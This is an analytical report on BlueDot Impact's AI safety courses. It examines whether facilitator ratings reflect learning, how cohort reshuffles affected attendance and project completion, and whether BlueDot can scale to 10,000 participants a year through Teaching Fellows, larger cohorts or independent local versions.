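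Even over many cohorts, facilitators' ratings aren't fully comparable, because BlueDot doesn't assign participants at random. It groups people by experience and tries to match them with a suitable facilitator. Someone who always leads undergraduates might therefore get lower ratings than someone who always leads professionals. Jones (2024) wrote in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that the undergraduate sessions BlueDot reviewed seemed less insightful. A fair comparison would have to account for who was in each group.

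### Do people learn more from the facilitators they like?

Even a precise rating would only measure what participants thought of their facilitator. Universities have used student ratings for decades, and researchers have often tested them in courses where several instructors teach separate groups that take the same exam. If ratings measure how much students learn, the groups with the highest-rated instructors should get the best exam results.

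Early reviews found that students' ratings of their teachers were related to how much the students learned. *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (Cohen, 1981) put the average correlation at 0.43. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) re-examined the evidence and found that this result depended on small studies. A small study can produce a large correlation by luck, and researchers are more likely to publish it if it does. The larger studies found little or no correlation, and an updated analysis of all the studies found no significant relationship between ratings and learning.

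Defenders of student ratings reply that the ratings were always meant to record students' experience, and that universities should combine them with other evidence. Exams are also a narrow measure of teaching. BlueDot wants participants to form relationships, question arguments and perhaps change careers, and a facilitator could help with all of these without raising anyone's test score. Still, the meta-analysis is a strong reason not to assume that the highest-rated facilitator teaches people the most.

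An experiment by Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*, is closer to BlueDot's situation. Students in introductory physics at Harvard either listened to a polished lecture or worked through the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions, then swapped methods for a second topic. Students scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test after the group classes, but they felt they had learned less and rated the instructor as less effective.

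The likely reason is that a clear lecture makes a subject feel easy, while working on a problem shows people what they don't understand. So a facilitator who explains everything smoothly, which BlueDot says it does not want, could get better ratings than one who makes the cohort struggle towards an answer.

Each comparison in the experiment covered a single class on one topic, and students took the test immediately afterwards, so it provides little evidence about what they remembered months later. When an instructor told a later group of students about the gap at the start of term, most said this improved their attitude to active learning. The bias may be smaller for BlueDot's participants, who have chosen a discussion course, than for students used to lectures. Some participants interviewed in 2024 said that discussing the material had shown them they understood it less well than they thought,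 and that they found this useful and motivating.

BlueDot has made a few attempts to measure learning more directly. In the June 2024 interviews, it asked participants to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which they had studied about eight weeks earlier. RLHF is a method of training AI models using people's judgements of the models' answers. Most participants gave an accurate but vague explanation, and few could describe in detail how the judgements are used to change the model. BlueDot did not report the results by facilitator and had no comparable answers from people who had only done the reading, so the exercise does not show how much of what participants remembered came from the discussions.

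The same course included comprehension questions that participants marked themselves. These could be a better starting point than a satisfaction rating because everyone answers the same questions. BlueDot would need to ask the questions before and after a session to separate what people learned from what they already knew. It would still have to combine results from several cohorts before comparing facilitators.

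### Facilitators also judge participants

At the end of the March 2024 course, BlueDot asked facilitators to name participants who seemed especially promising. Facilitators recommended 11% of the people whose applications BlueDot had marked "strong yes", its highest grade, and 5% of everyone else. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), which suggests that facilitators and application reviewers were looking for some of the same qualities.

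It doesn't show that either group could predict who would do well. "Strong yes" applicants were about as likely as others to submit a high-quality project (14% against 12%) or to miss at most one session (28% against 30%). Of the three comparisons, only the difference in recommendations was statistically significant. With three independent tests, there is about a 14% chance of at least one significant result by luck alone.

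Jones noted "a fair bit of variance" in how facilitators used the question. A generous facilitator might recommend three people from an average cohort, while a stricter one might recommend nobody from an excellent cohort. This matters more now that facilitators also act as talent scouts, because a participant's chances may depend partly on which facilitator they get.

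## Can BlueDot run more groups without worse discussions?

In July 2024 Jones wrote that the number of facilitators BlueDot could attract had usually limited the number of places on its courses, including that year's March alignment course. Staff had debated whether to accept every good applicant or just keep out weak ones, but the shortage of facilitators had left them little choice.

BlueDot tried to address a shortage of facilitators by giving some of them many more cohorts. Accepting weaker facilitators is another way to address a shortage, but it risks making the discussions worse.

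### One facilitator, ten cohorts

A Teaching Fellow with ten cohorts teaches as many as at least five standard facilitators, who take one or two each. BlueDot Impact advertised the role in mid-2024 as a new approach, although the March course already had some Teaching Fellows. The contract was for 15 to 30 hours a week over 16 weeks. Fellows also offered participants one-to-one calls. Jones credited the programme and other changes with increasing the number of places.

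BlueDot also said the role was good for participants. It reported that facilitators with several cohorts tended to provide better learning experiences, do more to help participants have an impact after the course, and give more nuanced feedback on the curriculum, but it published no data to support this.

Running more cohorts could plausibly make facilitators better, because someone who leads the same discussion five times in a week soon learns which questions don't get people talking. But BlueDot may have offered extra cohorts to facilitators it already rated highly, or the keenest facilitators may have asked for them. In either case, facilitators with many cohorts would look better even if the extra practice did nothing. A fairer test would follow the same facilitators as they moved from two cohorts to eight.

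The workload could also make discussions worse. A facilitator with ten cohorts spends 20 hours a week on video calls, repeating the same session plan. BlueDot Impact estimated two to three hours of work per cohort for the January 2025 round, which leaves at most an hour per cohort for preparation, messages and calls with participants. It also had demand for sessions at almost any hour, including nights and weekends. By the ninth cohort of the week, a facilitator might be less curious about ideas they had already heard from the first. BlueDot could check for this by comparing recordings from the start and end of a Fellow's week.

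Relying on fewer people carries another risk. If a Fellow with ten cohorts of seven falls ill, 70 participants lose their facilitator, and a Fellow who misunderstands a reading can mislead all 70. But BlueDot can coach five Fellows much more closely than 50 part-timers, and it gets more reliable ratings for each of them.

It isn't clear that the role still exists in this form. BlueDot still uses the title on its Frontier AI Governance course, but its general notice for facilitators, online in April 2026, mentions no separate grade, long contract or minimum of five cohorts. The notice lists "dedicated educators" as one of three kinds of suitable candidate and offers a lower rate for each extra cohort. People can probably still take on several cohorts, whatever their title.

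### Switching between cohorts

Participants in the March 2024 course made 1,052 requests to switch cohorts. Someone who couldn't make their usual session could pick another on the course site, or ask staff to find one if none of those suited them.

Staff handled 15% of the requests by hand, or about 158. These were the hardest cases because there was often no good session left, and Jones had to either overfill a cohort or put someone in one at a very different level. The automatic tool also broke at one point and often loaded slowly, which led to more manual requests. Manual requests fell quite a bit after BlueDot made people explain why they could not attend their normal session or switch automatically, though some people may have skipped the session instead.

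Switching helps people who would otherwise miss a week, but it makes the cohort they leave less stable. One participant complained that their cohort had only two or three regulars and would have preferred four to six. Few others raised this, and Jones thought BlueDot had the right balance between flexibility and stable cohorts. The trade-off remains in 2026, since Chris's rule of sending unprepared people to another session also makes cohorts less stable.

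### Why small cohorts keep appearing

BlueDot generally capped cohorts at about eight or nine people in the learning phase, and raised the cap when many people needed to switch. It kept project cohorts much smaller so that each person had more time with the facilitator.

A cohort of eight people can still shrink quickly. If each person decides independently whether to attend and has a 74% chance of doing so, the rate at the end of the March learning phase, about 3% of cohorts will have three people or fewer in a given session. At 54%, the rate for the first project meeting, about 28% will. Attendance probably varies more between real cohorts, because a bad time slot or a dull facilitator affects everyone in the group.

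BlueDot responded by disbanding the smallest cohorts and moving their members to others. In March 2024 it automated some of this work. After the June course, it reported that disbanding cohorts had still split people up or changed their regular meeting times, which frustrated some participants and facilitators. In one case it gave a cohort and its facilitator little warning and no option to continue, which it admitted was probably a mistake. Four people who know each other well may have better discussions than eight near-strangers, so BlueDot has good reason to ask a cohort before disbanding it.

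Growth helps with this problem. A course with five cohorts may have only one other session at a time that suits a participant, while a course with 50 may have several, including some at the right level. Jones found that the larger March course made cohort sizes easier to balance and let BlueDot be stricter about keeping those sizes healthy.

BlueDot also tried removing people who missed two sessions in a row, so that it could plan around those still attending. A bug removed some people by mistake and sent them confusing emails, and Jones saw no clear improvement in attendance. The idea may still be sound, since very few of the people BlueDot removed correctly complained.

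### The reshuffle before the project phase

BlueDot disrupted cohorts most when it rearranged them before the project phase of the March 2024 course, a decision Jones later called a mistake. Attendance fell from 74% at the last learning session to 54% at the first project session. One facilitator told Jones that "my cohorts had built a bond" that would have kept people involved, and that the new project cohorts were much less engaged.

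BlueDot kept cohorts together on its next governance course, and early analysis suggested that more people continued into the project phase. It did the same on the June alignment course, and project completion rose from 36% to 50%.

| Alignment course | Attended near the end of the learning phase | Attended the last project session | Submitted a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 44% (estimate) | not reported | 17% |
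| March 2024 | 74% or 71% | 39% | 36% |
| June 2024 | 67% | not reported | 50% |

BlueDot has given two attendance figures for March. Jones reported 74% at the last learning session, but the June review compares its own 67% at session 8 with 71% in March. The 71% can't be for March's session 8, which was the first project meeting and had 54% attendance. BlueDot may have corrected its records or counted differently, but it has not explained the discrepancy.

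Attendance therefore fell by either four or seven points between March and June. BlueDot suspects that the extra week it added to the June learning phase caused the drop. In March, though, attendance fell by only one point between the last two learning sessions, so another week of decline at that rate would explain little of the drop.

The rise in completed projects is harder to explain, because BlueDot changed so much at once. As well as keeping cohorts together, it gave participants:

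- a template for proposing a project and another for writing it up
- more explicit goals and check-ins
- clearer requirements for feedback from other participants
- examples of the best earlier projects

Any of these could have helped someone finish, and BlueDot wasn't sure what had made the difference. The participants may have changed too. After March, Jones planned to prioritize PhD students, who had the highest rate of high-quality projects, at 27%. Completion had also more than doubled between early 2023 and March 2024, when BlueDot did reshuffle the cohorts, so other factors clearly matter a lot.

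Keeping people together is still sensible, because many participants and facilitators disliked the change. To measure its effect, BlueDot would have had to keep half the cohorts together, reshuffle the rest and give everyone the same templates.

### Did attendance suffer as BlueDot grew?

The number of people BlueDot trained almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. Attendance on the alignment course was much higher in both 2024 rounds than in 2023, even taking the lowest figure. The 2023 attendance estimate is uncertain, but BlueDot has confirmed data for its October 2023 pandemics course, where 62% attended the last learning session and 25% submitted a project. Both 2024 alignment courses also did better than that, though by a smaller margin.

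This is the best evidence that BlueDot can grow without driving people away, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of the discussions. BlueDot was also improving its readings, website and exercises at the time, and someone can attend every session of a mediocre cohort to get the certificate. Attendance is an especially poor guide to discussion quality in the project phase, when some participants met their facilitator one to one instead of joining the group.

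The figures also come from longer courses than BlueDot runs now, and projects have since moved into a separate sprint. On the technical sprint, a mentor supports participants individually and leads a one-hour group check-in each week for four weeks, according to BlueDot Impact's *Mentor*, a notice online in April 2026. Shorter courses give people less time to drop out, but BlueDot still sometimes disbands or reshuffles groups, including on the sprint. It has not published comparable attendance figures for the current courses.

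### Is BlueDot training 10,000 people a year?

BlueDot probably cannot run more groups yet without worse discussions. Jack & Jill's recruitment listing describes BlueDot as growing from 3,000 to more than 10,000 participants a year, with 40 or more active facilitators. BlueDot's own pages do not confirm these numbers.

BlueDot Impact seems to have trained about 4,000 to 6,000 people in 2026, depending on which of its later totals is right. Around January, just over 6,000 people had ever taken its courses, according to its job notice *Community & Operations Generalist*. The total had passed 7,000 by April, and the current facilitator notice gives 12,000. BlueDot's timeline lists "Trained over 10,000 people" beside 2026, which is easy to misread as the number for that year, but elsewhere the same page gives it as the total for all years.

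BlueDot appears to have missed an ambitious target before. Its *Case for support 2024-2026* expected about 5,000 people in 2025. BlueDot's published totals for 2022 to 2024 add up to 4,800, so the January total of about 6,000 leaves only about 1,200 for 2025, if it was up to date. Even if that total was somewhat old, 2025 looks well short of the plan.

The aim for 2026 was higher still. In May *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* carried an AI-written summary of the same job that Jack & Jill advertised. The summary mentions enabling more than 1,000 participants a month and tracking progress by acceptance rates, dropouts and net promoter score, which is based on how likely people are to recommend something. A course could do well on all three measures while its discussions slowly got worse, especially if the readings were good.

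### How many facilitators would 10,000 people need?

With cohorts of eight, 10,000 participants a year would make 1,250 cohorts. If BlueDot has 40 facilitators, each would have to lead about 31 of them. The table shows the workload this creates on a five-session course if the facilitators work all 52 weeks.

| Participants a year | Cohorts of eight | Cohorts per facilitator | Sessions per facilitator each week |
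|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 500 | 12.5 | 1.2 |
| 6,000 | 750 | 19 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 31 | 3.0 |

At its likely 2026 pace, BlueDot needs each facilitator to lead one or two sessions a week, which is a normal load. At 10,000, each would have to lead three a week, every week of the year. Under BlueDot's assumptions about preparation, that would take 11 hours a week, which is manageable as a part-time job but a lot to add to a full-time one.

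Few people will facilitate all year. If each facilitator led two cohorts at a time for four rounds a year, BlueDot would need about 156 facilitators. Forty would be enough only if many became something like Teaching Fellows. So to reach 10,000, BlueDot must either find four times as many people who meet its stricter criteria or depend heavily on a small group.

Facilitator pay is unlikely to stop BlueDot from running more groups. At current rates, pay for a five-session course is about $156 per participant in a facilitator's first cohort of eight and $94 in an additional one. If two people drop out, those figures rise to $208 and $125 for each person who stays. A facilitator with three full cohorts costs about $115 per participant, so training 10,000 people a year this way would cost around $1.15 million, compared with the $71 million BlueDot has raised in total.

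Facilitators were also a minor part of the cost in 2024. BlueDot expected its total cost per student to fall from £1,200 to £550 as it grew. At the rates it listed for the longer courses, facilitator pay for a cohort of eight came to £148 or £118 per participant, roughly a quarter of the £550. Most of the savings from growth must therefore come from spreading the cost of staff, software and curriculum over more people, and BlueDot has little financial reason to use cheaper facilitators.

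Larger cohorts would be the easiest way to teach more people with the same number of facilitators. With ten people per cohort instead of eight, BlueDot would need 1,000 cohorts instead of 1,250, but average speaking time in a two-hour meeting would fall from 15 minutes to 12. In its notices, BlueDot gave the cohort size as six to eight people in 2024 and six to ten in the April 2026 copy. The new range allows larger cohorts but doesn't prove that cohorts have grown.

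BlueDot is still trying to increase its supply of facilitators. In August 2026, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed a job leading BlueDot's technical course whose duties included building "facilitator capacity".

### Letting other people run the course

BlueDot can reach more people without recruiting more facilitators if local organisers run its curriculum themselves. These organisers could teach people who don't get into BlueDot's own courses. In March 2025 BlueDot was accepting 28% of applicants to its alignment course and 47% to its governance course, according to *Why not just send people to BlueDot*, an essay by a community organiser named Gergo. Some participants in an online course run by AI Safety Hungary had missed BlueDot's deadline or been rejected.

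*Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses* (Landes, 2026) allows anyone to use and adapt BlueDot's reading lists, exercises and discussion documents if they credit BlueDot and make clear that the course is their own. They may not advertise it as a BlueDot course or issue certificates in BlueDot's name. BlueDot also shares most of its software but does not provide technical support.

For an official local cohort, by contrast, BlueDot reviews every application and cancels the cohort if too few local applicants meet its standard. This protects quality but limits growth again, because BlueDot has to approve everyone involved.

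With an independent version, BlueDot doesn't control who leads the discussion, who takes part or whether anyone has prepared, and it can't count on seeing recordings or comments. If it corrects a session plan halfway through a course, a group that copied the plan earlier may never notice. BlueDot asks organisers to email it the number of people who finished and any problems, but doesn't require this.

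Some independent programmes seem to hold people's interest. Gergo reports that AI Safety Collab, a volunteer-run programme that helps local groups run courses together, had taken about 400 people by early 2025 for the cost of a premium Zoom account. At BlueDot's rates at the time, paying facilitators for 50 cohorts of eight would have cost £47,000 to £59,000. Funders save this money, but the volunteers still give up their time.

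Its organisers later advertised a 63% completion rate and a satisfaction score of 8.9 out of 10 for earlier rounds. The completion rate looks close to BlueDot's 67% attendance in June 2024, but the organisers did not define completion. In 2025 the programme used BlueDot's curriculum for its governance track and a different one for its technical track. The results suggest that volunteers can run a course people like and finish, but nobody has compared their discussions with BlueDot's.

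Gergo concedes that local courses will probably run less smoothly than BlueDot's. Gergo advises student organisers who are new to AI safety not to put a lone professional over 30 in a cohort of students, and suggests sending that person to BlueDot instead. In Gergo's view, the two routes suit different people, and local groups can also offer contacts and in-person meetings that an online course cannot.

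AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, a current example, uses BlueDot's five units but selects its own participants and names its own facilitator. Its cohort of 10 to 12 is larger than usual for BlueDot, but it meets in person for three hours, so 12 people get the same 15 minutes of speaking time each as eight people on a two-hour BlueDot call. The course runs until 21 December 2026, so it has no results yet.
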